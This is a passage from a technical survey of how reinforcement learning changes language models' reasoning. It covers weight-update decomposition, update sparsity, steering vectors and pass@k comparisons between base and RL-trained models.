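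A second experiment changed the network's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The researchers used the original model to find eight directions in each layer that separated its two modes. While the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced the part of its activations along those directions with the original model's values. Correct answers fell from 74 out of 180 to 44. The original model got 34, so the replacement removed 75% of the gain. Replacing activations along eight random directions had almost no effect, and replacing them along the eight directions in which they varied most removed 22% of the gain.

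The reverse replacement gave the original model half the gain. These figures are rough because the total gain is only 40 correct answers. Longer and more reflective writing may not explain the whole gain. When the researchers pushed the original model partway towards thinking mode, it used about as many expressions of reflection as the trained model but scored only 29%.

The starting models had already learned to write long traces, so leakage may be weaker in a base model that has no separate thinking mode. A no-trace test carries the same risk in both cases, because a model can still reason when given an instruction such as "answer without reasoning". The RL-trained model may do this more often because training rewarded it for reasoning.

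A safer procedure starts the answer for both models, for example by opening an answer box, and allows only enough tokens to complete it. The experimenter should report how many tokens each model wrote before its answer and how many answers were invalid. For short answers such as AIME integers, the experimenter can instead calculate the probability each model assigns to the correct number immediately after this cue. This requires no sampling and prevents either model from writing extra text before its answer. It also detects small improvements on problems where both models would almost always give the wrong number.

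## Transferring the weight change instead of the text

An experimenter can transfer part of what training changed inside the network, either by adding a piece of the RL-trained model's weight change to the base model or by shifting the base model's activations. The base model then solves the problem without any borrowed text. If its accuracy rises to the RL-trained model's level, the transferred part is enough to produce the gain.

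### The update as a matrix

A network keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers (matrices), several to each layer. For each matrix, the update is the difference between the trained and base versions:

ΔW = W(RL) − W(base).

Adding all of ΔW to the base model simply recreates the trained model, so the interesting result is how little of it is needed. Singular value decomposition splits the update into components, ordered from largest to smallest:

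ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here each σ is a size, and each u and v is a direction, represented by a vector of length 1. When activations x enter the layer, the leading component adds σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ to the output. The dot product v₁ · x measures how strongly the pattern v₁ is present in the input, and the output shifts along u₁ in proportion. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, storing the leading component takes about 8,200 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the whole update.

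*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* kept only this component of each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full update, and added it to the base model.

### How much one component restores

The study covers models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and several reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and DAPO. On average, the models with only the leading component reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' scores, and a few scored slightly higher than the fully trained models.

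This figure is a ratio of two accuracies, not the share of the training gain recovered, so even a base model with no update can score well on it. After only 5% of a DAPO run, Qwen3-8B-Base already had an accuracy of 62.25% on MATH-500, which is 77% of its final 80.95%. A component model at 99.17% of the final accuracy would have recovered about 96% of the gain since that checkpoint. That is still impressive, but the ratio overstates how much of the gain was recovered.

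In a test of a very different kind of training, Qwen3-4B-Base learned by playing a simple form of poker against itself. Its win rate against one of Google's Gemini models reached 65%, or 62% with only the leading component. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 45% early in training to 77%, and the component alone also gave 77%. Poker teaches little mathematics, so much of this gain probably came from a better general way of responding. Forcing a model's opening words can produce similar gains without changing the weights.

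In the DAPO update, the leading component has only 19.3% of the size of the whole, so the researchers had to multiply it by about five to match the full update's size. Accuracy rose quickly as they increased the multiplier and peaked at about 70% of the full size, which is still more than three times the component's original size. The tested model therefore contains much more of this component than training put there. The experiment shows that a large change in one direction per matrix is sufficient, but not that the other components did nothing in the trained model. Some of them also improved accuracy considerably when the researchers added them alone, although less than the leading one.

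During training, the component also grew along a nearly straight line. At 40% of the DAPO run, the Qwen3-8B model averaged 46.30% on six benchmarks. Extending the line through the checkpoints up to that point raised the average to 53.31%, close to the finished model's 53.38%. Under GRPO, the same procedure reached 49.42%, compared with 51.52% after full training. Fitting the line required accuracies on the MATH-500 test questions, so the other five benchmarks are fairer evidence. Later training seems mostly to have moved the weights further in the same direction, as did exaggerating the update, which improved Qwen3's answers with thinking switched off.

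### Why the same test fails for distilled models

Distilled models gave the opposite result. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy as a percentage of the fully trained model's, first with one component and then with the largest 90% of components. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model guides the learner on text the learner wrote.

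| Training | Average size of update | Leading component | 90% of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 21.24 | 1.50% | 23.25% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 2.50% | 46.75% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 56.40% | 89.25% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 62.25% | 93.25% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The intervention in the top row seems to have damaged the model, probably leaving it worse than its own base, so 1.5% is probably not the share of what distillation taught that one component restores. The fine-tuned model in the second row started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which reached 62.25% after very little reinforcement learning. The untouched base model is therefore unlikely to score as low as 2.5% of a trained model's accuracy.

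The results across the rows also follow the size of the update exactly. Putting the full size of a large update into a single direction disrupts the model much more than doing the same with a tiny one, so part of the contrast may come from the enlargement and not from what the models learned. The enlargement can't explain all of the contrast, because the distilled model still fails with 90% of the components, when there is little left to enlarge. A fairer comparison would choose the best multiplier for each model and report the base model's score alongside.

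A distilled or fine-tuned model's weight change may still have a simple alternative that training didn't find. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites work that limited the change to each matrix to one component from the start of training and recovered 73–90% of reasoning performance. Cutting a finished update down to one component is a harsher test than training under that limit.

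### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

An update can also be small in that most individual weights stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps, the figure was 86.0%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of weights unchanged.

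The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the updates had almost the maximum possible number of components. This is consistent with the result for the leading component, because the count includes components too small to affect accuracy.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. In the run that used PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, 90.5% of the final weights matched those from the original run. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training. Updating the frozen weights was evidently unnecessary, although the researchers could only identify them by completing the training once.

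Later work attributes much of this sparsity to rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a number format in which a weight can change only in steps of roughly 1/256 of its value. A weight of 0.02 stays the same unless training moves it by about 0.00008. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that the training signal reaches nearly all weights, but that most of the resulting changes are too small to survive rounding. It cites another study in which the sparsity disappeared when training used a more precise format throughout. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes an account in which small training steps and the structure of the pretrained weights also contribute.

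Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight's size, and found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning 0.6–18.8%. The percentages depend on the criterion, but reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning under both.

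The changed weights may just be the ones whose changes were too large to be rounded away, which makes it less likely that they form a special reasoning circuit. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60.5% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates of different RL-trained models layer by layer and found no shared direction, whereas fine-tuned models converged on shared directions. An update that restores the gain shows where one training run stored it, and another run may store a similar gain elsewhere.

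### Steering the base model

Venhoff and colleagues leave the base model's weights unchanged and alter its activations as it writes. Their method turns the difference between the two models into a list of reasoning behaviours and a rule for when to use each one. They call the trained model a thinking model, and build the combination as follows:

1. The thinking model answers 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers split its traces into about 430,000 sentences and average the activations in each.
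2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct each average from at most three of a short list of directions. They try lists of 5 to 50 directions. Each direction becomes a category of sentence.
3. Another language model reads examples from each category and names it. The names include "Problem Decomposition", "Performing Calculations" and "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins".
4. The base model reads traces by the thinking model, and the researchers mark each token that it would not have ranked first. For every category they train a steering vector, a direction which, when added to the base model's activations at those positions, makes the thinking model's token more likely. A small extra network sets the strength.
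5. To solve a new problem, the base model writes while the thinking model reads along. A classifier uses the thinking model's activations to choose the category, and the software adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

The categories are fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the second step for one model with different random seeds, an average of 93.3% of the directions had a close match in the other run. A person also named 15 of the categories independently, and agreed fully with the language model on eight and partly on six.

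In one printed example, the problem is to find the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The hybrid of base model and vectors first gets 1 from a numerical search, then writes that this looks too low. It tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and correctly answers 17. The base model alone gets the problem wrong. The steering led the hybrid to check its result and search further, but the hybrid never proves that 17 is the maximum.

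The final version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (ICML 2026) tests nine pairs. Four of the thinking models are Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained from Qwen2.5 base models by reinforcement learning alone. Four are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the RL-trained models but only 11% for the distilled ones. The steering vectors also reproduced the thinking model's tokens much better when the categories came from an RL-trained model.

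Too little steering doesn't explain the failure, because on GSM8K and MATH-500 the software steered more tokens for the distilled pairs (12–23%) than for the RL-trained ones (5–12%). Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours the base model already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. *Sparse but Critical* found that imitation changes a model's wording at many more positions than reinforcement learning does. One vector per category may be enough to reproduce the few changes that reinforcement learning makes but too crude to reproduce another writer's entire style. The distilled models might then be harder to reproduce even if they had learned no new way to reason. Training vectors on distilled traces that another model has paraphrased into the base model's style would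 help separate the two explanations.

The difference in prompts could also inflate the 76%. The base model and the hybrid receive only the question in a bare question-and-answer format, so that the prompt doesn't encourage reasoning. The thinking models receive their usual templates and an instruction to reason step by step. Using the same format for the base model and the hybrid keeps that comparison fair, but some of the gap to the thinking model may come from its better prompt. The experiment lacks a control that gives the base model its best prompt and opening words without steering.

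### What changed from the preprint

The 2025 preprint drew a broader conclusion from weaker evidence, suggesting that distillation might also mostly teach a model when to use its existing skills. It tested five pairs, four of them distilled, and presented QwQ-32B as its example of a model trained directly with reinforcement learning. Its headline result, 91% recovery while steering 12% of tokens, came from QwQ on MATH-500. The final version, which has four purely RL-trained models for comparison, reverses the claim about distillation.

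The method changed as well. The preprint's hybrid included a general "bias" vector, which the researchers trained on whole stretches of the thinking model's text and not on any one category. On MATH-500 with QwQ, it accounted for most of the improvement:

| Condition | Accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
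| Bias vector and categories chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

Applying the right vectors at the right time added about 7 points, which is probably more than noise on 500 problems. But a vector that the researchers describe as capturing style and structure had already added 13.4 points.

The preprint's hybrid also tried several steering strengths for each token and kept the result to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability. The thinking model therefore influenced the choice of words, as in cross-sampling, as well as the behaviour. In the final version, the network that sets the strength uses the base model's activations instead, which removes this influence on word choice. The final version's training procedure also has no separate bias vector.

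These changes may explain why the preprint recovered about 60% of the gap on MATH-500 for the two larger distilled Qwen models, while the final average for distilled models is 11%. Several parts of the method changed at once, so the two papers can't show which one mattered.

Even in the final version, the thinking model reads everything and selects the behaviour, so the hybrid doesn't show that the base model could reason this well alone. It may also overstate how ready the behaviours are in the base model, because training a vector to produce particular tokens can create an effect that the base model had no use for before. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead calculated a direction for backtracking (abandoning the current approach) from the base model's own activations. Adding it made the related reasoning model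 backtrack but had no such effect on the base model. The base model already contained the direction, and training had changed how the network used it.

### Adding a small model's change to a larger one

An older method makes the transfer at the very end of the network. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. It runs a small model before and after training, takes the difference between their logits, and adds it to those of a larger untrained model:

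logits = large untrained + (small trained − small untrained).

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the factor by which training changed the small model's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose training raises the small model's probability of "Wait" from 10% to 40%. If the large model gives "Wait" 20%, the combination gives it 60% after rescaling.

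With small models of 7 billion parameters, this method closed 88% of the gap between Llama 2 70B and its chat version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. That chat training was not RLVR, so the figure does not directly measure reasoning gains from training with a checker. But the method showed early on that a change learned by one network can improve another without altering its weights, by acting only on the choice of the next token.

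### A stored gain can still act through the text

Restoring the gain with a small piece of the update shows that the piece is sufficient, but not what it does. Suppose the leading component only makes the model open with "Alright" and stop to check its work more often. The base model with that component would match the RL-trained model's accuracy, but the entire gain would be a writer effect. If the component instead made each calculation more reliable, the accuracy might be the same, but much of the gain could be a reader effect.

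Some evidence suggests that the component helps by changing the text the model writes. With the component added, the base model's top choice differed from the RL-trained model's token at far fewer points in the RL-trained model's traces. The unmodified base model also reportedly came close to full performance when it continued from the first 20 tokens written by the model with the component. Neither result rules out that the component also improves how the model handles text.

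To find out, the experimenter can fill the four cells using the component model instead of the RL-trained one. This means switching the component on or off partway through a response. At each switch, the experimenter has to clear the software's stored intermediate results and recompute them from the text. Otherwise, the base model would still use results calculated with the altered weights.

This precaution is even more important with steering. A steering vector changes the next token, but it also changes activations that the network stores and reuses at later steps, so a hybrid could benefit from information that never appears in its text. Having the unsteered base model continue the hybrid's unfinished traces would remove that information and keep only the text.

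## Whether the base model could have written the trace itself

If the base model does as well as the RL-trained model whenever it receives the RL-trained model's traces, the text of the traces accounts for the gain. But the base model may still be unable to write those traces itself, just as people can follow many proofs they would never have found. Transplanting a prefix c measures only its potential, P(correct | x, c). Whether the base model could have written c depends on p(c | x), the probability that it writes c unaided.

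Asking whether a base model could have written a trace also requires a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded it can in principle write any text, including every correct solution. Wei and colleagues therefore count only successful responses that are likely enough to appear within a fixed number of attempts. Much of the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds is about how many attempts to allow.

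### Success within k attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers don't know p, so they sample n responses, count the m correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain no correct one. With 16 responses, 2 of them correct, and k = 4, it is 1,001/1,820, so pass@4 is 45%. Putting 2/16 into the simpler formula as an estimate of p gives 41%, and that method is too low on average. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems.

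When k is large, pass@k counts rare successes and hides improvements in reliability. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 5.5% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%, because the base model almost always solved the first problem within 256 attempts and usually solved the second, which the trained model never solves.

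Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that in many open models, the base model's pass@k rises faster with k than the RL-trained model's and overtakes it at a moderately large k. They hypothesize that the base model already contains all the correct reasoning paths, and that reinforcement learning makes those paths easier to sample but reduces the range of problems the model can solve. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarize this argument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

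Catching up at large k shows that the base model could have found the answer, but the hypothesis is about reasoning paths. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts may do so with a very different trace from the RL-trained model's, so the result doesn't show that it could have written the transplanted trace.

### The Qwen3-4B pair at 256 attempts

Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on their 120 AIME problems. They sampled 512 responses per problem from each model and 256 from their token-swapping hybrid, in which the base model generates each token except where the two models' top tokens differ. The table shows pass@k in percent.

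| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.26 | 31.02 | 43.29 | 52.50 | 61.64 |
| RL-trained model | 19.77 | 39.41 | 51.85 | 57.10 | 61.40 |
| Token-swapping hybrid | 18.98 | 41.69 | 54.73 | 60.96 | 67.50 |

The RL-trained model leads the base model by 8 to 10 points up to 64 attempts, but the lead disappears by 256. The base model's score is also rising faster, by 9.1 points over the last doubling of attempts, compared with 4.3 for the RL-trained model. Qwen3-8B ends up similarly, with 68.33% for the base model and 66.82% for the RL-trained one. These results fit the pattern Yue and colleagues described.

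Training on mathematics can have a similar effect on other tasks. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, its average success on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded fell by 9.8 points.

The hybrid nearly matches the RL-trained model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) and solves more problems within 256 attempts (pass@256). It also keeps more of the base model's variety, with 9.7 distinct openings in 16 responses, about midway between the two models. Mixing whole responses from the two models doesn't have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues took 92% of responses from the RL-trained model and the rest from the base model, pass@1 matched the hybrid's but pass@256 was only 61.45%. Changing the RL-trained model's temperature from 0.6 to either 0.4 or 0.8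 lowered its pass@256.

The hybrid leads the base model by 5.86 points, or about seven problems. The 95% bootstrap interval runs from −0.33 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with a lead of ten points or with none. The hybrid's lead over the RL-trained model is almost the same size, at 6.10 points, but its interval (0.82 to 11.02) just excludes zero. These results don't show that the hybrid beats the RL-trained model but only ties with the base model.

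The lead over the base model also shrinks as the number of attempts grows, from 11.4 points at 64 attempts to 8.5 at 128 and 5.9 at 256. If that trend continued, the base model would catch up at roughly a thousand attempts.

A hybrid attempt takes more computation than an attempt by either model alone, because both models process every token. Hybrid responses average 6,217 tokens, so each takes about 12,400 model steps. The base model's responses average only 3,248 steps, so it could make about 980 attempts with the computation used for 256 hybrid attempts. The RL-trained model could make about 490. These figures are rough, because steps late in a long response take more computation than early ones. Still, with about 980 attempts, the base model would be close to the point where its curve might meet the hybrid's. Its pass@512, which could be calculated from its 512 responses, would be a somewhat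 fairer comparison than its pass@256.

Small samples can also make one model seem to solve problems that another can't. On eight of the 120 problems, the base and RL-trained models both failed all 16 attempts in the main experiment, while the hybrid succeeded in 12 of 128 attempts (9.4%). With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 3.6%. The researchers had picked these problems because the hybrid solved them, so its first score was partly luck. They don't count these as problems the RL-trained model can't solve.

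### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach the correct answer by luck. A model that guessed uniformly among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a flawed solution can still end in the right number.

Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, a measure they call CoT-Pass@K. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each trace several times, and the researchers calculated the score in three ways, accepting the reasoning as correct if at least one verdict, a majority, or all of them were favourable.

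The base model caught up with the trained model and overtook it when only the final answers were judged. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 when the reasoning also had to be correct, at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the base model could solve most problems correctly with enough attempts, either because they were easy for it or because it had seen them in pretraining.

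This weakens the argument from answer-based pass@k, because some of the base model's late successes on AIME were probably lucky. The 61.64% in the Qwen3-4B comparison may also reflect some luck, since the checker graded only final answers. Wen and colleagues also explain how training with such a checker can still improve the reasoning. If correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning, it is rewarded more often, and training makes it more likely.

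The new measure depends on the judge. A reasoning-trained judge may be more likely to accept traces written in a style like its own, which would favour the trained model. The researchers inspected cases where a model had a few right answers but no accepted trace, and they agreed with the reasons given for rejecting the traces. Because that check covered only rejected traces, it could not catch wrongly accepted ones. At k = 1,024, a single wrong acceptance can make a problem count as solved, so these errors matter more as k grows.

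### Likely tokens can form an unlikely trace

*Sparse but Critical* measured how highly the base model ranks the RL-trained model's top token choices. It looked at positions in the RL-trained model's text where the divergence between the two models exceeded 0.1. More than 80% of the DAPO model's top choices were among the base model's top three, as were over 90% of SimpleRL's. The base model gave a probability below 1% to only about 5% of the DAPO model's top choices and to almost none of SimpleRL's.

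Wei and colleagues found similar overlap in text written by the base model. At the 10% of positions where the base and trained models differed most, they shared an average of 6.9 to 9.0 of their ten most probable tokens. The trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three 89.3% to 99.4% of the time. These ranges cover two base models, three benchmarks and training on either mathematics or instruction following. For mathematics training tested on AIME, the top-three rate was 91.8% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 96.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

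So reinforcement learning mostly chooses among tokens that the base model already ranks highly. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' view that it teaches a model when to use skills it already has. But each ranking is conditional on the preceding text. Text from the RL-trained model may already contain many choices that the base model would rarely have made, and text from the base model covers only situations that it reaches by itself.

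A trace needs all its choices together, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose the base model gives each of the RL-trained model's preferred tokens a probability of 30%, which would normally put it in the top three. The chance that the base model makes all the required choices falls quickly with their number:

| Required choices | Chance in one attempt | Chance in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | nearly 100% |
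| 5 | 0.24% | 46% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.15% |
| 250 | about 10⁻¹³¹ | effectively zero |

The last row corresponds to the 250 tokens that the RL-trained model supplies in an average hybrid response. It exaggerates the difficulty, because any particular long text is extremely unlikely. Even if the base model gave every token of one of its own 3,248-token traces a probability of 99%, its chance of writing exactly that trace again would be less than one in 100 trillion. Many of the 250 tokens are paraphrases that the base model could replace with its own wording. The difficulty depends on how many of the choices the solution really needs. Going by the table, the base model might well find a trace that depends on five, but almost certainly won't find one that depends on ten.

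Sampling settings can rule out a plausible token. Zhang and colleagues sample at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, so the software keeps only the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Suppose the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, the top token's probability rises to about 98% and the cutoff removes the other two. The token that started at 8% can then never appear at that point, however many times the model is sampled. A base model that fails at these settings may still succeed with less restrictive sampling.

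### Sharpening the base model's own distribution

If the base model already contains good traces but rarely samples them, a better sampling method might find them without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du propose drawing whole responses in proportion to a power of their probability:

target(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^α, with α > 1.

Power sampling makes probable responses more probable and improbable ones less probable. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose a response begins with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response that begins with A has a probability of 6%. B has only one continuation, so that complete response has a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 1/4, the model begins with A about 84% of the time. With α = 4, power sampling begins with B more than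 99% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is far larger than ten times 0.06⁴. It favours beginnings that lead to a few very likely responses over those with many possible continuations.

Calculating the target exactly would mean considering every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which repeatedly rewrites part of the text and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. Zhang and colleagues tested this method with α = 4, generating each response in 16 blocks with ten MCMC steps per block and the usual limit of 8,192 tokens. Accuracies are in percent, and greedy decoding means temperature zero.

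| Benchmark and base model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Power sampling | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.10 | 71.80 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 75.98 | 74.60 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15 | 46.80 | 49.65 | 59.27 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 10.00 | 16.67 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.58 | 13.33 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
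| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 20.83 | 23.33 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

On MATH-500, power sampling helped all three base models, but it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Karan and Du had reported results close to GRPO's on the same benchmark. On AIME, power sampling did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling, and it never clearly beat greedy decoding.

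Power sampling's gain on MATH-500 seems to come from solving the same problems more consistently rather than solving new ones. Over eight runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. It solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, and it missed ten that ordinary sampling solved.

Long responses also caused problems for power sampling. On AIME, 22.4% of its responses had no final answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling, and the share ending in repetition roughly doubled. The method risks repetition because each repeated phrase is highly predictable and lowers a response's probability only slightly. But missing answers explain only a small part of the gap between power sampling, which averaged about 10.9% over the 120 problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, and the RL-trained model, which scored 19.32%. If power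 sampling had left no more answers missing than ordinary sampling did, and the extra answers had been as accurate as the rest, it would have scored about 12.4%.

This failure doesn't show that the base model can't write the right traces. Power sampling favours probable text, and the base model may assign a higher probability to a wrong solution than to a correct one. On the AIME problem about pairs of integers, where the correct answer is 117, the base model's most common answer in 16 ordinary attempts was 168. Sharpening could easily make such a mistake more frequent. Training with a checker's reward can make a correct solution more likely even if it starts out less probable than a wrong one, provided that the model samples it at least occasionally during training.

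### Evidence that training extends the model's reach

Some researchers think that the base model catches up because training usually stops too early. Liu, Diao and colleagues made this case in *ProRL* (2025), a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and Diao's team found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. The team suggested that earlier experiments had often used a single kind of task and stopped before the model could really explore. The Qwen3-4B model comes from step 460 of a run on mathematics alone, so its 61.40% is weak evidence about what longer and more varied training could do.

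Programming gives clearer support for the view that reinforcement learning (RL) widens a model's reach, because a working program is hard to guess. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled DeepSeek model its developers started from. On most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the RL-trained model had clearly higher pass@k, measured with up to 1,024 attempts. But the starting point was a distilled model, so the result doesn't show that RL would extend a base model's reach in the same way.

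In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO directly to base-model checkpoints saved along the way. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the narrowing in earlier studies comes from the fine-tuning stage and that direct reinforcement learning expands what a model can do.

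A base model that trails at 32 attempts could still catch up with more. In the Qwen3-4B pair, the RL-trained model was still 8.6 points ahead at 64 attempts, but the two were level at 256. That RL-trained model also had no fine-tuning stage, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause of the pattern, unless question-and-answer text in Qwen's pretraining had a similar effect. Format may also account for part of the gain. The untrained versions couldn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them eight worked examples, while the trained versions got none and had been rewarded for correct formatting.

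Other results suggest that reinforcement learning builds on what pretraining supplies. Direct training was less effective on the harder MATH problems until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters improved its accuracy but hardly changed the gain from reinforcement learning. Versions with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Some runs from the earliest versions failed to improve, and the reported gains exclude those runs.

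Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separate the two questions more directly. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers could see which ones a model never found. They grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation. For each opening b,

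P(solve via b) = P(begin with b) × P(finish correctly | b).

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and sampled 320 responses to each of 150 problems at several stages:

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The model's reach first grew and then shrank during training. Fewer than 3% of the base model's responses had a valid format, so the growth by step 50 may mainly show that the model had learned how to present its answers. That growth may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears against the view that the base model catches up. Scoring the base model's expressions without the format rule would help show how much reach training added. Between steps 50 and 275, the model lost the ability to solve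 33 problems and gained no new ones. It solved none of the 33 even with 2,048 attempts at each.

The lost solutions were mostly still within the model's ability. At step 275, the model completed a solution with a chosen opening 1.8% of the time on its own, and 21.2% of the time when the researchers supplied that opening, meaning the first number and operation. At step 50, it succeeded from a supplied opening 11.3% of the time. Training had made the model better at finishing from a given opening but had made many openings much rarer. The model used 28 openings at step 50 that it never used in 320 attempts per problem at step 275. When the researchers supplied these openings, the model succeeded 52.9% of the time at step 275 and 47.5% at step 50, a difference that could be noise.

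The later model is better at finishing a solution from the same opening, so training did more than make existing solutions easier to sample. But it reaches fewer solutions unaided than the model did at step 50, and Zhou and Li conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't broaden the range of problems a model can solve. Both models had already had some reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't measure how much finishing improved from the base model.

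Their results on ordinary mathematics also conflict with the explanation from Bansal and colleagues. Across six benchmarks, direct reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B raised pass@1 from 37.9% to 51.0% but left pass@64 almost unchanged (75.4% before and 76.0% after). In OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning and preference training (DPO) raised pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%. Only the model with earlier fine-tuning gained reach. However, the two models also differ in pretraining data and training recipe, so the order of the stages may not determine whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reach.
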